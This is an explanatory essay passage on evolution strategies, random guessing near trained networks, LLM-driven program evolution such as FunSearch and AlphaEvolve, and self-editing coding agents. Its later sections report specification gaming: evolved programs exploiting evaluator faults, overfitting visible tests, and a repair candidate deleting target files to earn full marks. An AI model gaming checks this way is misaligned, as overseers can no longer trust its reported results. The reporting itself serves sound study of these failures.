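For the first parameter, the weighted sum is 1.1 + 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.8, and dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives 2. For the second, the sum is 1.1 − 1.3 + 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.4, which gives −1. These two values are exactly the gradient, the rates at which the score changes with each parameter. The method computed them without using the formula behind the score.

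### The noise of many parameters

The answer was exact because the four perturbations covered every combination of signs. With random perturbations, the estimate is right only on average, and its error grows with the number of parameters, d.

Suppose the score changes in a straight line in every direction, with true gradient g, and subtract the starting score from all the others. Each copy then contributes (g·ε)ε to the estimate, where g·ε measures how far the perturbation happens to point along the gradient. The average contribution is g, but its expected squared length is (d + 2) times that of g, because a copy that scored well gets credit for all d of its changes, most of which had nothing to do with the score. Averaging over N independent copies leaves an expected squared error of

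(d + 1)|g|² / N.

The error is therefore about as long as the gradient when the number of copies, N, equals the number of parameters, d. With a billion parameters and 30 copies, it is nearly 6,000 times as long. This is Friedberg's credit-assignment problem again, but here averaging over enough copies solves it.

Gradient descent avoids the problem by using the network's internal structure. After an ordinary run (the forward pass), a backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus from the error back through each layer, which gives the effect of every parameter at once. The backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward pass, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. Minsky considered it a great virtue of random jittering that the sampling effort grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, but for a large network that is far more computation than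 a backward pass needs.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that the expected evolution-strategy update, meaning the average over infinitely many copies, converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. The perturbations have to shrink because a random vector of d numbers has a length of about √d. If σ shrinks too slowly, the update can grow without limit even on smooth landscapes. Because the theorem applies only to the expected update, it does not reduce the noise in an update estimated from a finite sample.

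### When a score is all there is

A backward pass needs a network and an error that vary smoothly with the parameters. Many useful scores don't vary smoothly, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a robot stays upright. An evolution strategy needs only the final score. Sarkar and colleagues used one to repair a 7-billion-parameter language model after rounding its weights to whole numbers between −127 and 127. At first the rounded model could solve none of the mathematics problems they gave it, but it gradually recovered the ability to solve some.

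Reinforcement learning can also handle such scores, but it varies its actions during the task, so it has its own credit-assignment problem, which gets worse with delay. A player who makes a thousand moves and then learns only that the game was lost must work out which moves were at fault. An evolution strategy perturbs the network once and then lets it play the whole game, so the number of changes it has to evaluate does not depend on the game's length. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 theoretical analysis in which the exploration needed in parameter space grows as the square of the number of parameters, while the exploration needed in action space grows as the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the delay. This analysis implies that evolution should do better when the network is small and the reward is long delayed.

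The third, practical advantage is that thousands of computers can score copies at the same time, because copies within a round do not depend on each other. Each computer has to report only one number, because the others can rebuild its perturbation from the seed of its random number generator. Computers that share the work of gradient descent have to exchange gradients, which contain a number for every parameter.

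Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning both guess from scores how to improve, so when an evolution strategy wins, the result does not show that it could match the training that gives large language models most of their ability. That training comes before any reinforcement learning and consists of predicting the next piece of text. The prediction error is smooth and available at every step, and a backward pass uses it to compute how to change every parameter.

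### Games, evolved learning rules and guessed weights

Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived evolution strategies in 2017. Qiu and colleagues credit them with being the first to scale the method up to deep neural networks, and their results were comparable to reinforcement learning on simulated robots and video games. Because the method could run in parallel on 1,440 processor cores, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in about ten minutes. On the video games, however, it generally needed more gameplay than competing methods. Another group found in the same year that an evolution strategy with a large enough population could approximate ordinary gradient descent on an image network of about three million parameters, but a population that large requires a lot of computation.

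Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber, also in 2017, tried an even simpler method on Atari games. They used a genetic algorithm with only mutation to train networks of up to about four million parameters, and it performed about as well as the gradient-based methods of the time. They also ran the baseline that Minsky had asked for, which was to draw networks at random and keep the best. The genetic algorithm usually did better than this random search, but on some games the best random network outscored one trained with DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning method.

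A result like that may be better evidence that the test is easy than that the search is good. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio had made this argument in 2001, when random guessing solved several benchmark problems of that period. They concluded that the problems were too easy, and that random guessing "cannot be viewed as a reasonable learning algorithm".

AutoML-Zero, which Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published in 2020, evolves learning algorithms instead of weights. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from an example. The parts start empty, and mutation fills them with basic mathematical operations. Random search does poorly on this problem because as few as one candidate in 10^12 was accurate, even on simple tasks. Evolution's advantage over random search grew as the tasks got harder. Evolution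 found small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, then added refinements that human researchers also use, such as averaging the weights over time.

This project attempted what Friedberg's did but had the opposite outcome, probably mainly because of the score. A program for computing AND is either right or wrong, whereas a slightly better learning rule classifies slightly more images correctly. The researchers still chose the operations and the division into three parts, and the tasks were small even by the image recognition standards of the time.

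Researchers have also used random guessing to study gradient descent. Neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and many researchers believed that these networks generalise to new examples because gradient descent steers them towards good solutions. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a method they called guess and check. They drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified all the training examples correctly, then tried that network on new examples. On small datasets, networks found this way were about as accurate as those trained by gradient descent.

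The ability to generalise therefore seems to come largely from the network and the data, and a network found by evolution need not be worse than one found by gradient descent. This does little to support guessing as a practical method, because the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the size of the dataset. If a random network were equally likely to sort images into two classes in every possible way, one draw in 65,536 would fit 16 images, and about one in 10^30 would fit a hundred. Real networks are more likely to produce simple patterns, which improves the odds, but Chiang and colleagues still had good reason to keep their datasets small.

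### Fine-tuning language models with thirty copies

Until recently, few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on language models, which have billions of parameters. Qiu and colleagues tried it anyway, on models that their developers had already trained. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into a target. From 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The population had only 30 copies. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement-learning methods for language models, as the competition:

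| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy performed best on all seven models tested, even though it used the same settings for every model and the researchers tuned the reinforcement-learning methods separately for each. Its population of 30 was tiny compared with those in earlier work. Qiu and colleagues say earlier studies used populations of 10,000 or more for much smaller networks, while Sarkar and colleagues give 1,440 as the largest that Salimans used.

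The size of the lead probably depends partly on the task and the settings. Sarkar and colleagues also found a lead on Countdown (35% against 23% for GRPO, with equal hardware and time), but the two methods performed similarly when they fine-tuned Qwen models.

Errors in the gradient estimate do harm only in directions that affect the score, which may explain how these results are possible despite the noise. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the noise formula gives an error about 15,000 times as long as the gradient, which would seem to rule out any progress. But if only ten directions mattered for a task, the noise in the remaining billions would be harmless, and the error within those ten would be about 60% of the gradient's length, small enough for steady progress.

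Independent evidence supports this view of fine-tuning. A 2020 study found that fine-tuning often succeeds when changes are confined to a small random part of the parameter space, and a 2026 study taught models mathematical reasoning by adjusting only 13 parameters. A network with random weights has no such small set of useful adjustments.

### Guessing near a trained network

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested a method without evolution, called RandOpt. It makes copies of a trained model, perturbs each at random, scores each once, keeps the best K, and has those K vote on each answer. No copy's score affects how another is generated, so the search is undirected until the best K are selected.

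RandOpt, with 5,000 guesses and 50 voters, mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and an evolution strategy that used the same training computation. The tests covered models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and tasks ranging from arithmetic to chemistry. Because all the guesses can run at once, a cluster of 200 processors brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

Such a small number of guesses can be enough only if the density of solutions is high. Gan and Isola measured this density as the probability that a random perturbation of fixed size improves a model's score by at least a given margin. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the density rose steadily as models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. On some tasks, most perturbations improved the score. The perturbed copies that gained most on one task tended to lose on others, which is why a vote among copies chosen for the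 task works better than any single copy.

Some of the improvement came from correcting the format of answers and from voting, which would help any method. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 12.3% of a 3-billion-parameter model's answers changed from wrong to right, while another 19.0% had already been right but in a format that the marking program rejected. Voting raised the accuracy of one small model, fine-tuned by an evolution strategy, from 42.6% to 61.2%. When Gan and Isola gave PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy 50 votes each on Countdown, all three reached about 79%.

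Still, the search does not work without the earlier training. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to untrained networks, accuracy stayed near zero at every size, and RandOpt also failed to improve a trained model of 0.1 billion parameters. They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without training, a thousand perturbations barely changed its predictions, and none came close to a given straight line. After the network was trained on waves, lines and several other shapes, its perturbed copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some were nearly right. When it was trained only on straight lines, it already predicted them so well that no perturbation could help.

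RandOpt's success is therefore consistent with the arithmetic of undirected search, because gradient descent on an enormous amount of human text had already made good guesses more likely. The gains also flatten out as the number of guesses grows. Gan and Isola suspect that larger improvements lie outside the dense neighbourhood, where good solutions might again be very rare.

### Starting from random weights

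Evolution can train small networks from scratch. Sarkar and colleagues trained three-layer networks this way on 16 control tasks and games. They also ran the most ambitious of these experiments so far, training a language model from random weights without any gradients.

EGGROLL made evolving large models practical by simplifying the random perturbations applied to each copy of the model. Normally every copy needs its own full table of random numbers for each layer, which means a million numbers for a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others. EGGROLL fills the table by multiplying a random column of 1,000 numbers by a random row of 1,000, so it stores only 2,000 numbers. All the copies can then share the main calculation, and each adds a small correction of its own. For models with billions of parameters and large populations, this made training about a hundred times faster. The update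 can still be more complex than any one of these tables, because it averages over many of them.

The language model had six layers, each 256 units wide, and used only small whole numbers, which rules out ordinary gradient descent. It learned to predict text one character at a time, and was scored in bits of surprise per character, so lower is better. The model did badly with a population of two copies, but with 1,048,576 copies it reached 3.40 bits. A Transformer (the usual design for language models) of the same depth and width, which Sarkar and colleagues trained by gradient descent, reached 3.58.

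That is an achievement for a method that uses only scores, but the comparison favored it. The evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The other model had a different design and was trained with the plainest form of gradient descent, using just 16 sequences of text per step. Neither model predicted text well. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a predictor using only how often each letter follows another would score about 3.3 bits on English without punctuation. The test text here was more varied, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but large language models score below one bit.

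A network of this depth and width has a few million parameters, so a population of a million copies is within about a factor of five of the number at which the noise formula predicts an error as large as the gradient. Fine-tuning succeeded with 30 copies of a model with a thousand times as many parameters. If training from scratch needs a population that grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute it needs relative to gradient descent will grow in the same proportion, and training a model with billions of parameters this way would be hopeless. Sarkar and colleagues applied their method to a model of 14 billion parameters and raised its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%, but that model had already been through ordinary training.

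None of these experiments produced a capable language model without gradients. In all the impressive cases, gradient descent trained the model first, and evolution or random guessing made the final adjustments.

Natural evolution seems to have worked in the other order. It produced a human brain that could learn; the genome has far too little room to specify the strength of each connection. Gan and Isola mention the Baldwin effect, a long-standing idea in biology that evolution tends to find starting points from which learning within a lifetime is quick. Imitating this would mean evolving a compact learner and letting it set the billions of weights, so the noise formula would apply only to the learner's description. Of the experiments here, AutoML-Zero comes closest to testing this plan, and the learners it found were small image classifiers that used gradient descent.

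## Evolutionary systems in which a language model proposes the changes

In some evolutionary systems, a language model rewrites programs, and selection acts on the results. The model's own weights stay fixed, unlike when an evolution strategy fine-tunes it. Researchers have used such systems to improve on long-standing results in mathematics, and Google runs some of the evolved code in its data centres.

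### Once round the loop

In 2022, Joel Lehman, who co-developed novelty search, and his colleagues used a language model to mutate programs that built simulated two-dimensional robots. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that improved on the best known results for open mathematical problems.

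One of these is the cap set problem, which concerns strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of strings in which no three add up to 0 in every position, counting 3 and 6 as 0. For example, it cannot contain 00, 11 and 22 together, because they add up to 33. The largest cap set for two digits has four strings, and nobody knows the largest size for more than six digits. With eight digits, there are 6,561 strings and about 10^1,975 collections.

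To use FunSearch, a person writes an evaluator and a skeleton, which is the fixed part of the program. Here the evaluator counts the strings in a valid cap set, and the skeleton repeatedly adds the highest-priority string that doesn't break the rule. Only the function that sets the priorities evolves, and it starts by giving every string the same priority. If ties go to the lowest number, the skeleton then collects exactly the strings without a 2, and there are 256 of them when the strings have eight digits.

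FunSearch stores the functions it has tested in a database with their scores. For each new attempt it draws two of them, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them in a prompt, the worse as version 0 and the better as version 1. The prompt ends with an empty version 2, which the language model fills in. The evaluator then runs the skeleton with the new function. If the program crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, FunSearch discards the function. Otherwise the function enters the database and may appear in later prompts.

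The descendants of one early success could soon fill the database, so FunSearch divides it into islands, which are populations that evolve separately. Every four hours it empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island.

The experiments used about a million samples from the model. In four of 140 runs, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 eight-digit strings, larger than any previously known. On a related problem, the researchers noticed that an evolved function treated groups of digits symmetrically, so they restricted the search to symmetric solutions. This raised the proven lower limit on how fast cap sets grow with each extra digit from a factor of 2.2180 to 2.2202, while the best proven upper limit is 2.756. Much of the increase therefore came from people who read the evolved code and redesigned the search.

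### From 49 multiplications to 48

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions of 10 or 20 lines to whole files with hundreds of lines. The system uses stronger language models, which return a list of replacements to make in the parent program, and it can use around 100 hours of computing time to test one candidate. It also has a second way of protecting variety, which is to balance scores against properties such as a program's length and complexity, so that an unusual program can survive beside a higher-scoring one (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

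Its best-known result concerns multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For 56 years nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that needed fewer and could also be used to multiply larger matrices block by block.

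Finding such a method with r multiplications amounts to writing a certain three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of r simple tables. Gradient descent can search for this sum from a random starting point, but it may get stuck or produce numbers that are only approximately right.

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve a standard program of this kind to evolve. The evaluator ran each version on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. It scored each version by the smallest r it reached and the share of starts that reached that r, so a version could improve its score without setting a record.

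The successful program needed 15 mutations. These included replacing the optimiser, shrinking the starting values, adding random noise that fades during the run, and adding a penalty that pulls every number towards a whole or half number, so that rounding gives an exact answer. The program found a method with 48 multiplications. The researchers improved on the best known count for 14 of the sizes they tried. In each case, gradient descent still did the numerical search, and evolution redesigned the program that ran it.

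The saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of blocks would need about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) was sceptical of the practical value. He pointed out that the new method uses complex numbers, and that multiplying two of those takes three ordinary multiplications, so the true count for ordinary matrices could be as high as 144. The same month, Dumas (2025) removed this objection in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, with a version that uses only fractions.

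AlphaEvolve matched the best known constructions on about 75% of more than 50 other mathematical problems and beat them on about 20%. Google also used it on its own systems. An evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average, and faster matrix code cut training time by 1% for Gemini, the model family that powers AlphaEvolve.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). They found that formulating a problem well, or telling AlphaEvolve about a relevant theorem, could determine whether it improved a bound or got stuck. Davis had complained that Google did not disclose how many hours people had spent on its results or which problems AlphaEvolve had failed to improve on. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026),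 a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, supports his suspicion about the hours, since it found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide the system to valid solutions.

### Fewer samples and self-editing agents

FunSearch used millions of samples and AlphaEvolve thousands. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) used 150 on one of AlphaEvolve's problems, placing 26 circles in a square of side 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve had raised the record from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and ShinkaEvolve slightly exceeded that.

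ShinkaEvolve reduces the number of samples it needs in three ways. It rejects near-copies of existing programs before testing them, switches between several language models according to how much each one's recent proposals have improved on their parents, and offers several rules for choosing parents. One rule chooses each program with probability proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the program's rank. With four programs and α = 1, the best becomes the parent 48% of the time and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. Setting α to 0 makes all four equally likely, while a very large α means the best is almost always chosen.

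Some of this efficiency came from the prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) point out in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice, such as varying the circles' sizes and placing some at the corners. All three of their runs with that prompt reached the published result, compared with one of three runs with a prompt that contained hardly any expertise.

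The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents, programs that let a language model read, write and run code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent uses the record of its own performance on a set of coding tasks to propose a new feature, then writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

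The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot. The language model did not change, so the gains came from changes to the code around it, such as better editing tools and ways of using one attempt to review another. The agents also could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

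The SWE-bench figures should be treated with caution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) has since rated the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed to solve, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Memorization alone can't explain the rise in scores, because the first and last agents used the same model, but later agents may have made better use of what it had memorized.

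Newer systems let more of the process evolve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

### What selection adds

Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve needs evolution by giving the language model the same initial program every time. This version did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Removing the background information from the prompts, or using only a small language model, also lowered the scores. Zhang and colleagues found that the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when every change started from the latest agent instead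 of one from the archive, and also when the original agent made all the changes.

Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Repeated sampling asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, then shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully and asks for another batch. Neither uses scores to decide which programs get descendants. Each method had $20 per problem and used models from the same family. These are their results on six of the nine mathematical problems, with AlphaEvolve's published results, which probably cost far more:

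| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Points that avoid small triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
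| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both also beat it on eight of ten programming-contest problems. When the researchers rewrote the uncertainty problem to cover a larger class of functions, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482. Their reformulation produced a gain roughly twenty times what AlphaEvolve had achieved on the original version.

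Some details of these results weaken the case against evolution. Two of repeated sampling's four successes were ties, and ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. Sequential sampling did better overall than repeated sampling, so seeing earlier programs does seem to help a model. The clearest case for a longer search is the kissing number problem, where none of the $20 methods came near 592, the record before AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve reached 593, but expert guidance may have contributed as much as evolution to that result.

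Evolutionary systems also differ in performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system beat ShinkaEvolve and another open-source program on six of nine problems with equal budgets. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. But that simple system was itself evolutionary, so its result is evidence against elaborate designs and only weak evidence about whether selection is needed.

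In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, each run lasting 100 rounds. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same family of programs. The most common kind of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

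They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and used a standard optimiser to tune only their numerical settings, with 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In one case, the best program from the run scored 0.521, while a tuned intermediate program scored 0.886. On these problems, evolution had made most of its useful changes by the middle of the run, and an ordinary optimiser could have made the remaining improvements with fewer tests.

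### Mutations that know what they are doing

The best program in a typical mathematical run was only six edits away from the starting program. In the Avida population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, the EQU function took 111 steps to evolve. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but Avida's route was longer mainly because its mutations replace instructions at random, while a language model reads the parent program and its score and has learned from a vast amount of human code what a sensible improvement looks like.

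Pelleriti and colleagues measured how reliable such proposals are. For each of 36 moments when a run had reached a new best program, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. For the typical prompt, all ten new programs ran. They almost never matched the original program, but the median result was 76% of its score. These breakthroughs therefore depended less on luck than mutations in Avida do, because the model was already likely to propose something nearly as good.

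Using a language model to propose changes heavily biases the search even before selection begins, because the model's sampling distribution strongly favours working programs and familiar techniques. Repeated sampling from the model is still undirected search in the strict sense, but it succeeds for the same reason that random guessing near a trained network does. The Darwin Gödel Machine resembles Turing's child-machine scheme, except that a language model, rather than an experimenter, diagnoses weaknesses and proposes changes.

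Supporters of evolutionary methods can argue from these results that selection always worked and that older systems lacked a good source of variation. Programmers had to design the mutations by hand for each kind of problem, and most random changes to code are useless. Romera-Paredes and colleagues regard their model mainly as a source of varied, grammatically correct programs with occasional good ideas, and their results depended little on which model they used. The 512-string cap set and the 48-multiplication method were also new, so no model could have copied them from its training data.

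Alternatively, evolution may work well here because most of the necessary knowledge is already in the language model or comes from people. The number of samples fell from millions to thousands as the models improved, and AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, does better with a stronger model. People supply the evaluator, the starting program, the formulation of the problem and often advice on how to solve it.

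Both readings are reasonable explanations of how new algorithms are found. The second is more convincing when applied to the proposal to evolve a general intelligence, because the loop starts with a model that can already write competent programs, and gradient descent on human text produced that model. The loop's success does not show that selection could have produced such a model from random mutations.

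Evolution might still help improve existing AI systems. The 1% saving in Gemini's training time is a small example. Zhang and colleagues also envisage agents that rewrite the scripts for training new models, but they left this for future work because of the cost. In that case, evolution would improve a general intelligence whose basic abilities came from training.

### The need for an evaluator

All these systems need a program that can score candidates without human help. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, the score shows how much better one candidate is than another, and a person can isolate the part to be evolved. Theorem proving did not meet these conditions in 2023 because it was unclear how to score a partly correct proof. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope. Davis objects to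 a headline that called AlphaEvolve general-purpose, because the need for automatic scoring limits it to a narrow range of problems even within mathematics.

Scoring becomes difficult when the candidate is an agent that reasons instead of a packing of circles. Lange and colleagues evolved agents that answer questions from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and Gideoni and colleagues examined how reliably such agents can be scored. The questions have definite answers, but an agent's answers vary between attempts. Reducing the random error in its measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take about 60 attempts at each of 30 questions. That is 20 times the usual amount of testing, which already costs $1 to $10 per agent.

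With less testing, selection tends to pick agents that scored well by luck. The agents that each automated method selected scored more than ten percentage points lower on a new year's questions, while asking the model several times and taking the most common answer scored about five points lower. The new questions were probably harder, but that affected both approaches.

A score for general intelligence would have to cover far more than one competition. It would need to include problems new to both the candidate and its ancestors, because an agent selected on a fixed list may become good only at that list. It would also have to reward small improvements at every stage and require little enough computation to be repeated thousands or millions of times. Tests exist for many separate abilities, but nobody has combined them into a score with all of these properties.

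Zhang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by assuming that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible for an agent that improves itself by writing code, but coding is only one kind of intellectual work. A language model could also do the judging, as one optionally does in AlphaEvolve for qualities such as simplicity. Selection would then favour whatever the model rates highly, so it could favour better reasoners only if the model could recognise them.

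A score can also rise without any improvement in the ability it is supposed to measure. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs for programming contests on hidden test cases. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning their programs improved on the visible cases but got worse on the hidden ones. Some evolved programs also exploit faults in the evaluator.

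## How evolved results differ from what their designers intended

An evolutionary algorithm copies the candidates that score well, however they earned the score. Any behaviour the environment allows can raise a candidate's score, including behaviour the designer never considered. That environment includes the evaluator's faults, so a candidate that happens to benefit from a fault leaves more copies than one that attempts the intended task and scores lower.

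For decades researchers fixed such faults and moved on, and the stories spread mostly by word of mouth. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers on the field's mailing lists for first-hand accounts and received 90. They selected 32, from the work of more than 50 researchers, and the journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020. The collection sorts the stories into four groups: scores that did not measure what the designer wanted, results that depended on faults in software or hardware, valid solutions nobody expected, and resemblances to living things.

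### Falling instead of walking

Karl Sims scored each of his simulated animals by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead of walking, the population at first evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Some added a somersault, which carried them further.

Height raised a creature's score because a taller body travels further when it falls. If a rigid pole 20 metres tall topples about its base, its midpoint ends up 10 metres away along the ground, an average of one metre per second over the ten-second test. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Every small increase in height raises the score, so selection steadily favours towers. Walking needs several joints to move in a coordinated rhythm, and early progress towards that may add very little to the score. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the program started measuring.

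Peter Krcah, who later bred simulated creatures to jump, had to correct his score more than once. He first measured the greatest height reached by a creature's centre of gravity. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well without moving. He then measured how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better than before. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked their foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, high into the air.

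Both of Krcah's scores measure jumping well enough for an animal with an ordinary body. They failed because selection could also change the body, and the second score ruled out only the loophole he had already seen.

### Free energy and missing files

Sometimes the score was reasonable but the program that calculated it was faulty. Sims's simulator originally used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. For example, the energy of a weight on a spring should stay the same, but Euler's method multiplies it by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the length of the step and ω measures how quickly the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times faster, the energy grows about 21,000-fold over the same number of steps.

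Sims's swimming creatures had the same kind of error as a simulated spring. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved controllers applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the values rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

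GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved version always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched target files, and many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One candidate had deleted the target files, and after that the test had nothing to compare outputs with and gave every program full marks.

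Lehman and colleagues also describe cases in which the score left out something that any expert takes for granted:

| What the score measured | What the researchers wanted | What evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of a set of lenses | A better optical system | A design with one lens more than 20 metres thick |
| Energy of a group of carbon atoms | A new low-energy molecule | All the atoms at the same point |
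| Alignment of echoes from underground explosions | A map of the rock layers | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks |

Physicists trying to evolve a carbon molecule corrected their energy model to keep the atoms apart. The next result violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Circuits that depended on the room

Testing candidates in the real world removes the simulator's errors, but it also allows evolved designs to exploit anything else in the laboratory. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved circuits on a chip whose cells a computer can reconfigure. He wanted a circuit in a 10 × 10 corner of the chip to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or external timing components. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat, and many people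 thought the task was impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson ran a population of 50 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, and the final circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

He then held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Some had no wired path to the output, yet holding them constant made the circuit perform worse. They may have affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and depended on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

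Thompson had deliberately left selection free to use the silicon's physical behaviour, so this was hardly a cheat, and the collection lists his circuit among the valid surprises. But his scoring didn't test whether the circuit worked on another chip or at a lower temperature. Someone who wanted to sell it would have had to test every candidate on several chips at several temperatures.

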